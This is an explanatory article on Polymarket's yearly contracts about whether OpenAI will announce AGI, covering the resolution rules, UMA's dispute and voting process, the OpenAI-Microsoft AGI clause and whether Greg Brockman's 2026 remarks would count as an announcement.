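# Polymarket's contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI

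## What the contracts ask and how Polymarket settles them

Polymarket is a betting site where people trade shares in the outcomes of future events, such as elections, court rulings and product launches. Since the end of 2023 it has run yearly contracts on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will announce by 31 December that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed meaning, but people use it loosely for a machine that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, rather than one thing, such as playing chess. The current contract runs to 31 December 2026.

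A Yes share pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement in time, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. The losing share pays nothing. Since one share of each will always pay $1 between them, the two prices add up to roughly a dollar. In May 2026, Polymarket's page for the current contract, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), listed Yes at 14 cents and No at about 86 cents. Someone who bought 100 Yes shares at that price spent $14 and will get either $100 or nothing if they hold them to the end. That bet breaks even on average if the chance of an announcement is 14%, so traders read the price as a 14% chance, called the implied probability. The buyer can also sell early if the Yes price climbs to, say, 20 cents, and keep the difference whatever OpenAI does later.

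### The rule of the 2026 contract

Polymarket tells traders to read a market's rules before they buy, because the title only describes the question. The rules, or resolution criteria, determine the resolution, which is the decision that Yes or No has won. The AGI contract's rules are three sentences long.

The announcement must come from "OpenAI or an official representative of the company". A declaration by a rival laboratory, a government or a panel of scientists that OpenAI had built AGI would not be enough for Yes to win. A post on OpenAI's website clearly qualifies. Other cases are less clear, because Polymarket doesn't list the official representatives or explain how to tell whether an executive is speaking for the company or for themselves.

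The speaker must announce that OpenAI "has created" an AGI, so a forecast that AGI will arrive next year is not enough, and neither is a plan to build it. The wording of the title and the rule differs slightly. The title says "achieved AGI", which could describe a stage that a company has reached, while the rule says "created an artificial general intelligence", which sounds more like a particular system that exists. A trader could cite this difference to dispute whether a vague statement counts.

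The deadline is 31 December 2026, Eastern Time. If the whole of that day counts, the cut-off is 9 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

The contract's primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The two would usually agree. They would conflict if, for example, newspapers reported an executive's loose remark on a podcast as a declaration of AGI and OpenAI's press office denied it. The word "primary" suggests that the denial should prevail, but the reporting also counts, and the rule sets no order of precedence for a conflict. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a June 2026 entry in a tracker that grades how tightly each contract specifies its sources, puts this one in the class "multiple sources, no tie-break".

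The largest gap in the contract is that it does not define AGI. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Polymarket did not include that definition in the contract. Nor did it name a benchmark that the system must pass or an outside body that must examine it. Yes would therefore win if OpenAI announced AGI based on a system that fell well short of the charter's definition, and No would win if OpenAI built a system that fully met the definition but did not announce it.

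Polymarket's page could easily mislead traders about what the contract requires. In May 2026, a market commentary beside the rule said the price was low partly because an independent panel has to verify any AGI claim. The contract has no such requirement. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a panel in the deal they announced on 28 October 2025, the day the contract opened, and it concerned the rights of those two companies.

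Polymarket also does not require the announcement to be a press release or signed statement, or to use particular wording, as long as it conveys that OpenAI has created an AGI. People could therefore disagree about whether a remark such as "Welcome to the AGI era" counts, which OpenAI's president made on 3 September 2026 without formally declaring AGI.

### The contracts of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Polymarket has used this wording three times, changing only the year. The first contract opened on 30 December 2023. According to Polycoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, a tracker's record of the trading, it drew about $907,000 in trades and resolved No on 31 December 2024. The most profitable account made about $47,000 by betting on No. Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* gives the same trading total, while Struct's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI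 in 2024* gives $1 million from 3,032 traders.

The December 31 date is best read as a deadline for the announcement. Read literally, "announces that it has created" an AGI "by December 31" could also cover a January announcement about a system that OpenAI had finished in December. Under that reading, Polymarket would have had to keep the 2024 contract open into the new year to see what OpenAI said, but it closed the contract promptly.

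The 2025 contract was smaller. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists about $358,000 in trades from 1,000 traders. The last trades were at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No, so traders considered No nearly certain. Struct's entry doesn't include the formal resolution, but the contract almost certainly resolved to No, because the rule requires that outcome if there is no announcement, and in May 2026 Polymarket still said OpenAI had made no official claim.

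The 2026 contract opened at 11:01 a.m. Eastern Time on 28 October 2025. By 11 June 2026 it had drawn about $78,000 from 504 traders, according to Struct. That is a steep fall from 2024, but the comparison favors the older contracts because their totals cover their full terms, while this one still had more than six months to run.

### How UMA decides the result

Polymarket normally relies on UMA, an outside system known in cryptocurrency as an optimistic oracle, to declare the winner. An oracle supplies facts to a program that holds money and cannot look them up itself. UMA is optimistic because it accepts an answer as true unless somebody puts up money to challenge it.

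The process starts when someone proposes a result. Polymarket describes this step as open to anyone, but since September 2025 it has been able to limit proposals in individual markets to a list of approved accounts, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The change came from *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposed a new version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage. UMA passed the measure on 6 August 2025, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. ClearMarket lists the 2026 AGI contract as one of the restricted markets.

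To join the list, an account must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with more than 95% of them correct, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Risk Labs, which manages the list, updates it every month and removes accounts that no longer qualify. The list had 37 accounts at the start and 177 by November 2025. UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with the August before. The comparison is UMA's own and covers a short period, but a drop of that size is believable for the routine markets that The Block had in mind, such as sports and crypto prices. It's less clear how much the list helps with a contract like this one, because a good record of reporting football scores does little to qualify someone to judge whether an executive's statement amounts to an announcement of AGI.

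The proposer puts down a bond, typically $750. If the proposal is right and nobody disputes it, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond. Proposing No on the AGI contract in the summer of 2026 would have been too early, because OpenAI still had months to announce AGI.

A two-hour challenge period follows, during which anyone can dispute the proposed result, because the list restricts only proposers. If nobody does, the result stands, trading stops, and holders of the winning shares can redeem them for $1 each. If OpenAI doesn't announce AGI and nobody disputes the result, the 2026 contract could settle within hours of a correct proposal.

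To dispute a proposal, a challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's. The first dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new challenge period, and only a dispute in that round lets UMA's voters decide the market. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the code that connects UMA to Polymarket's newer markets, notes that the proposal disputed in the first round still goes to the voters, but the market follows the result of the replacement round. OpenZeppelin treats this as a deliberate way to keep the behaviour of the older system, in which the first dispute also produced one replacement.

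Getting a binding vote therefore takes two disputes, which at the usual rate require $1,500 in challengers' bonds. That deters disputes over a contract this small. A trader with 500 Yes shares can receive at most $500 if the contract resolves Yes, and would have to be very confident to risk $750 on how voters will read an ambiguous sentence.

Before a vote, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which anyone can submit evidence in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord. Then the holders of UMA's token decide. They are not experts on AI or OpenAI, and nobody appoints them. To vote, they must stake their tokens, which means locking them into the voting system, and a bigger stake carries more votes. According to UMA's *Voting*, a voting round lasts 48 hours. Voters submit encrypted answers during the first 24 and reveal them during the second 24, so that nobody can wait and copy the majority.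 Polymarket says a disputed resolution takes four to six days in total, so a dispute over something OpenAI said on New Year's Eve would run into January 2027.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes two thresholds that a vote must meet (DVM is short for Data Verification Mechanism, UMA's name for its voting system). At least 5 million tokens must be cast, a figure UMA set when it launched this version in 2023, and 65% of all staked tokens must be cast for the same answer. If a vote misses either threshold, the question moves to the next round. Under the launch settings, the request can be deleted after four such failures.

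Voters also lose part of their stake when they miss a vote or get it wrong. At launch, the penalty was 0.1% of the stake per vote, so a holder with 10,000 staked tokens would lose 10. The system shares out the forfeited tokens among those who voted correctly, and the correct answer is whichever one wins the vote. UMA describes the design as a Schelling point, a term from game theory for the answer that people converge on when each is trying to guess what the others will choose. Voters on a football score can expect the others to choose the true result. When a contract on AGI doesn't define the term, a sensible voter would spend little time on what OpenAI's system can do and much more on how other voters are likely to read the words "announces" and "created".

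Perhaps Polymarket's most important means of influence is the clarification, which it can publish under the label "Additional context" after trading has begun to deal with unforeseen circumstances. Polymarket says that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question, and that voters should consider it when they settle a dispute. Clarifications are not formally binding. In the newer system that OpenZeppelin reviewed, they are informational and do not change the question put to the oracle.

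In practice, UMA's voters had never gone against a clarification as of March 2025, according to UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025). UMA's example is a January 2025 dispute over a market on whether the United States would ban TikTok that year. In its clarification, Polymarket pointed out that a law banning the app had taken effect and added that the market should therefore resolve to Yes. UMA presents this as context for the voters, who keep the final say, but it reads more like telling them the answer.

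The same could happen with AGI. If OpenAI makes a borderline statement in the last weeks of December 2026, a two-line note from Polymarket on whether it counts would probably decide the outcome before any token holder voted. Polymarket is also free to publish nothing, in which case voters would have only the rule's three sentences to guide them.

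## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

When Polymarket opened its first AGI contract at the end of 2023, an announcement by OpenAI would have mattered far more to Microsoft than to bettors. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI under agreements that reduced its rights once OpenAI reached AGI, terms the press came to call the AGI clause. The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI and Microsoft a reason to fight the announcement. The two companies rewrote it in October 2025 and dropped it in April 2026, so an announcement would have had quite different consequences depending on when OpenAI made it.

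### The agreements of 2019 and 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than by building a product, because it did not want to change its focus. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercializing them. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". Microsoft could expect to sell some of the technology OpenAI built before AGI, but OpenAI would keep AGI for itself.

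In public, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, with the skill of a world expert in each. The contract's definition was plainer. It became public in 2026, when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

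OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, but accounts conflict on what Microsoft would then have lost. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's own account, in which Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and the companies' other commercial terms did not cover any AGI system. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models but would have had no claim to the new one. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Microsoft's existing licenses would have ended too. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. OpenAI's own wording probably deserves the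 most weight, but it was a summary of a contract that outsiders could not read.

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing the test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

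This test makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early backers' returns, and under the test Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could pay those returns in full. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned dossier that cites court filings, gives Microsoft's target returns as $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on one in 2021 and $60 billion on one in 2023. If those figures are right, Microsoft's returns made up $92 billion of the $100 billion.

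OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked distant. But the test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a new system met it years before the money came in. The press reports do not make clear how the profit test fitted with the board's power to decide.

### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, which Microsoft (2025) published as a short joint statement. They announced the full agreement on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Neither company said who would sit on the panel, and TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* points out that they also didn't say who would choose the members or how the panel would decide. Transformer's *What you need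 to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that it was unclear which definition of AGI the panel would use.

According to OpenAI's (2025) summary of the terms, some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel, while others lasted until fixed dates or were worded more loosely.

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
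| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service as host of OpenAI's API, the interface that developers use to build on the models | "until Artificial General Intelligence" |
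| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's IP | When OpenAI declared AGI |

The biggest change for Microsoft was that a declaration of AGI no longer threatened its rights to models and products, because those rights ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Its research rights still depended on the panel. They covered the methods OpenAI used to develop its systems, but not model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft would keep its rights to all of those even after the panel had verified AGI.

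That left the revenue share as the main sum at stake. Transformer reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft roughly 20% of its revenue. The published terms gave no end date for these payments other than the panel's verification of AGI, so without it OpenAI could have owed them indefinitely.

If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had taken six months to decide, the phrase "until AGI" in the exclusivity terms would not have settled whether OpenAI could move its API to another cloud in the meantime. The full contract may have dealt with this, but the public summary didn't. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the problem to one with catastrophe bonds, which shift the financial risk of hurricanes and floods from insurers to investors. After vague terms led to long lawsuits, the industry moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind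 speed at a specific location. OpenAI and Microsoft had no such measure for AGI, and a panel with unpublished criteria was at best a partial substitute.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that the announcements did not change the October terms, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The companies still did not publish the definition.

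### The agreement of April 2026

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms after all. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarizes reporting by The Information that OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their contract. This concern seems to have been the immediate cause of the revision and to have had little to do with AGI.

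Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, which The Decoder reports had been 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't give the cap, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion and forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would owe that much on $190 billion of revenue.

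The evidence that the AGI clause is over is a phrase in the announcement, which says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison takes the phrase to mean that the clause is over, "as far as I can tell", and notes that The Verge came to the same conclusion. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause, while The Decoder reports without qualification that the clause is gone.

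They are very likely right, judging by a comparison with the October terms. The revenue share now has an end date and a cap. The exclusive rights that were to last "until AGI" no longer exist, and the license to models and products already ran to a fixed date. The April announcement doesn't cover Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, so in principle the panel could survive for that purpose alone. It probably hasn't, since Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

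### Declaration, verification and announcement

The declaration, verification and announcement of AGI could have happened separately, though people often confuse them. A declaration was a formal claim by OpenAI, under its agreement with Microsoft, that it had reached AGI. Verification was the panel's confirmation of that claim, and was part of the agreement only from October 2025 to April 2026. The announcement that Polymarket asks about is a public statement, which OpenAI could make without taking any step under a contract.

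OpenAI could, for instance, have declared AGI to Microsoft in confidence, and Polymarket's traders would have had no announcement to settle on while the news stayed private. Or an OpenAI executive could have told a conference audience that the company had created AGI. That alone would probably not have changed Microsoft's rights, but holders of Yes shares would have had a good case for payment.

The panel widened the difference because Polymarket's rule never mentioned it, so an announcement that the panel had not verified could have resolved the contract to Yes. If nobody disputed that result, traders could have collected their money within hours, while the experts might have needed months. If the panel then rejected OpenAI's claim, it would have been too late for anyone holding No. Commentary on Polymarket's page still cited the panel in May 2026 and was almost certainly out of date about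 Microsoft too.

### How the clause affected OpenAI's reasons to announce

Before October 2025, declaring AGI could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, and OpenAI's executives seem to have seriously considered it. In mid-2025, during tense negotiations over turning OpenAI into a more conventional company, they discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft*. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they believed they were close to declaring it.

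That claim would have been weak because programming is a single occupation, while the contract's definition covers most economically valuable work. OpenAI might also have had to show that the agent could generate $100 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith, though Windows Central expected such a case to take a very long time.

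A long case would have hurt OpenAI too. It relied on Microsoft for computing power and wanted its support for the restructuring, which Microsoft gave in the October deal. Threatening to declare AGI was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI than declaring it, because OpenAI could bargain with the threat and still sign an agreement. This may have helped the traders who bet on No in 2024 and 2025, although a simpler explanation for those results is that OpenAI had nothing most people would have accepted as AGI.

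Under the panel, OpenAI still had a large incentive to declare AGI, because verification would have ended the revenue share. But its own declaration was no longer enough. It would have had to persuade outside experts, and a rejection would have embarrassed a company that was about to sell shares to the public. A cautious management would have waited until it had a system that the panel was almost sure to approve.

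Since April 2026 a declaration has had no known effect on the Microsoft contract, which arguably makes an announcement more likely. OpenAI's executives can now call a system AGI without starting a legal fight over billions of dollars, and no panel will contradict them. The word is also useful in marketing. In June 2026, around the time OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Altman set a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI could build a product launch around that phrase, which its lawyers would have had good reason to object to while the clause was in force.

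The opposite argument is that OpenAI has lost its best reason to announce AGI. It used to need a declaration to end its payments to Microsoft. Those payments now end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reaches the cap, so OpenAI has already negotiated much of what a declaration could have given it. The formal process, which was the most likely source of a clear, dated statement that OpenAI had reached AGI, is also gone. Other contracts could still give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that a large contribution from Amazon to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. But OpenAI has already filed for a listing, and going public would be a much easier way to meet that condition than declaring AGI.

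Both arguments are sound, but each applies to a different kind of announcement. Removing the clause made a formal declaration less likely and an informal claim more likely, though neither effect looks large. For almost seven years OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and never did, so losing that reason can't have lowered the odds by much. Nor had the clause kept executives from talking loosely. Reuters notes that on a podcast in late 2025, when the panel was in place, Altman was already speaking of having built AGI. Traders don't seem to have thought the change made an announcement likely either, since Yes stood at only 14 cents in May 2026.

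The change mainly affects the kind of evidence Polymarket traders are likely to get. A declaration under the old clause would have set off a public fight between OpenAI and Microsoft that nobody could have missed. An announcement now is more likely to come in a speech, an interview or a product launch, with no legal consequences to show how seriously OpenAI meant it.

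## Which statements would count as an announcement

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. Whether a remark like that is enough for Yes depends on Polymarket's short rule, which comes down to four tests:

1. The speaker is OpenAI or someone who officially represents it.
2. The claim is about a system that OpenAI itself created.
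3. The system already exists.
4. The speaker means the claim literally, not as a joke, a slogan or a figure of speech.

The rule states its requirements about the speaker, the creator and the system's existence more or less explicitly. The requirement that the claim be literal is only inferred from the word "announces", and it causes most of the difficulty.

### Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing

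Brockman was launching GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software much as a person does. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack, a technology news site, on the briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old Microsoft clause, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

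Other reports include stronger statements from Brockman. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and added that "it might be about this model". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that AGI came in bits and pieces, not in one big moment, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first.

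A trader holding Yes would first point out that Brockman co-founded OpenAI, is its president, and was presenting its main product at its own briefing. The rule accepts "an official representative" as an alternative to the company, so the trader wouldn't need to show that OpenAI had adopted his view as policy. Brockman had also been more cautious earlier in 2026, when he described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI*. Since he used to give a percentage and now says "we're there", he seems to be reporting that OpenAI has reached AGI.

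His answer about a formal declaration also weakens the case for Yes less than it seems to, because the rule doesn't contain the word "formal." The only known formal procedure for declaring AGI ended with the Microsoft clause. If traders now insist on a formal declaration, it's hard to see what OpenAI could do to satisfy them.

The Yes holder could then cite the rule's provision for "a consensus of credible reporting". Several outlets attributed the claim to the company and not just to Brockman. Axios did so in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and so did International Business Times in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, according to the company, and cited the definition in OpenAI's charter.

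The case for No rests on the words "announces that it has created". Brockman gave an opinion and repeatedly marked it as one, with "for me personally", "I think" and "might". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told The Washington Post he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Companies don't usually leave the public to decide whether what they are announcing is true. Brockman also didn't declare AGI outright when a reporter gave him the chance.

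It is unclear whom he meant by "we". "We are now in the AGI era" could describe a period everybody is living through, regardless of who built the technology. "We're there" could refer to OpenAI or to the world. Axios took him to mean that OpenAI had reached AGI, which is the natural reading because he was launching an OpenAI model, but it is still a paraphrase.

OpenAI's written material better supports the No side. The company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by presenting the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, not as an AGI. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI". The rule makes official information the primary source, so OpenAI's own material counts for more than the headlines, which also disagreed with each other. Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI*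 is much more tentative than the headlines from Axios and International Business Times.

No has the better case, mainly because of how Brockman answered when asked about a formal declaration. A direct question is the best available check on what a speaker means, and he responded by talking about what kind of concept AGI is. But if he had said "Astra is AGI, and we built it" in the same room, even without a blog post, Yes would have been very hard to argue against.

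Whether Astra is AGI doesn't directly affect the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test that Astra nearly aced, said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Yes could still win even if both are right. But voters who think a claim is absurd may be quicker to decide that the speaker didn't mean it.

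### Attempts to resolve the contract

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known report of anyone proposing a Yes resolution after the briefing or disputing one. Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market with its own AGI contracts, is known to have issued a clarification about Brockman's words. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the press could easily have missed a failed proposal on such a small Polymarket contract, and the contract's status since September remains unconfirmed.

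If nobody made a proposal, that wouldn't mean traders agreed on No. Only approved accounts can make proposals in this market, so an ordinary holder of Yes shares could not have started the process. Someone with an approved account could have, but had good reason not to, because they would have risked their bond, and perhaps their place on the approved list, on the meaning of "we're there".

Brockman's September remarks could still matter in January 2027, because the rule sets a deadline for the announcement but not for disputes about it. When someone proposes No after the year ends, a Yes holder can dispute the proposal and cite the remarks, though the cost of forcing a binding vote may deter holders from doing so.

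### Statements by Altman, an employee and Nvidia's chief executive

Other remarks about AGI are easier to classify, because most of them clearly fail at least one test.

| Statement | Official speaker? | About OpenAI's own system? | System exists now? | Meant literally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026: "I think we're there" | Yes | Probably | Yes, with hedges | Disputed |
| Brockman, earlier in 2026: "70 to 80% there" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
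| Altman, August 2026: forecast of an internal AGI by the end of the year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altman, 2026: AGI is "sort of" here | Yes | Unclear | Hedged | Doubtful |
| An OpenAI employee's tweet | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably a joke |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026: "AGI has arrived" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Altman said in TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. That forecast isn't enough for Yes, but the contract could still resolve Yes if he said publicly in December that the system existed, because that statement would pass all four tests. The system could remain internal, since the rule does not require OpenAI to release anything. If he told only his staff, there would be no announcement unless the news leaked, and then people would argue about whether a private remark can count as one.

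Altman has been much vaguer elsewhere. On the Sources podcast, before the Astra briefing, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age. He added that many people would look at current models and say AGI is there, but this describes other people's opinions. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance. A Yes holder would struggle to argue that these remarks amount to an announcement, and a No holder could cite them as evidence that OpenAI's management doesn't treat such talk as one.

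Altman's podcast remark about having built AGI is a near-precedent. He made it in late 2025, while Polymarket's contract for that year was open with the same wording, yet the last trades that Struct lists still priced Yes close to zero. Traders evidently didn't expect a loose remark by the chief executive to earn them a payout. This is only a rough guide to the Brockman case, since a podcast is a more casual setting than a product launch and nobody seems to have put the 2025 remark to a vote.

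A claim by an ordinary employee would fail the speaker test, even if the employee were serious. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, once discussed whether a tweet from an OpenAI employee could count toward a similar question, and one of them replied that it was "definitely a joke". The setting can matter as well as the job title. Aidan Clark and Mia Glaese, who work on OpenAI's research, also spoke to reporters at the Astra briefing. If one of them had declared Astra an AGI there, a trader could fairly have argued that OpenAI had put them there to represent it. The same statement on a personal account would be much weaker evidence.

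Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the clearest claim. On 6 September he wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. By Fortune's count, he had declared AGI twice before. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he left that standard out of the September post. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. Huang does have one, since his company sells the chips used to train AI.

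Huang's post doesn't count as an announcement under the contract because he doesn't represent OpenAI, even though his company is a major supplier and partner. The clause on credible reporting doesn't change this. That clause is for establishing whether OpenAI made an announcement, and accurate articles about Huang's opinion would not show that it had.

### How Kalshi and Manifold word the question

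Kalshi's contract on whether any company will announce AGI has a much stricter rule than Polymarket's. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, gives the rule in its listing *When will any company achieve AGI?*. The company must officially announce, and explicitly state, that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" don't qualify on their own. To exclude unknown firms that simply issue a press release, Kalshi also requires at least two of its listed business news sources to cover the company's profile or finances.

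"Welcome to the AGI era" would fail this rule because it doesn't state that any company has achieved anything. "I think we're there" comes closer, because "there" plainly refers to AGI and the rule permits the verb "reached". But a reader has to infer both the company and the achievement, which the word "explicitly" seems meant to rule out. Huang's post would also fail, because he credited AGI to OpenAI and the rule requires a company to claim it for itself.

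Kalshi's contract on OpenAI alone is far shorter. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces "that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". It has no list of excluded phrases, so it looks looser than the any-company contract, but it is stricter about sources than Polymarket's because it mentions neither representatives nor press reports. Brockman spoke at a closed briefing, and the public knows his words mostly through journalists, so Kalshi could reasonably refuse to count them until OpenAI published them.

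By contrast, Manifold's question *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, which ran to the end of 2025, counted hints as well as claims. Its creator adopted the charter's definition of AGI and included "a weak claim to AGI by OpenAI's official actions or statements". The main example of a hint was OpenAI excluding a particular system from Microsoft's licenses, which under the agreement at the time would have implied that the system was AGI. If the question had still been open in September 2026, Brockman's remarks would have had a good chance of counting as a weak claim.

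The rule is so broad that much depends on who applies it. The question's creator admitted that the judgment would be subjective and promised not to trade. Traders disagreed about whether particular events counted. When OpenAI presented its o3 model alongside the creator of a benchmark with "AGI" in its name, one trader thought it might count and another thought it fell short. Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI led at least one more trader to buy Yes, though knowing how to build AGI is different from having built it. Later, the traders expected a moderator to resolve the question in the creator's place, and one complained that they were now betting on how a moderator would interpret the creator's interpretation.

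### The Cardi B dispute

Even carefully worded contracts require judgment, and two sites can judge the same event differently. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced on a porch with other celebrities during Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing along. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether she would perform. Traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on the show's performers and more than $10 million into a Polymarket contract, according to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026).

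Kalshi decided that her appearance was too ambiguous to call. It used a rule that let it settle at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's contract initially resolved to Yes, but traders disputed that result. On Kalshi, 100 Yes shares therefore paid $26. On Polymarket, they would pay $100 if the result was upheld and nothing if it wasn't. One Kalshi trader who had bet on Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, and asked for $3,700.

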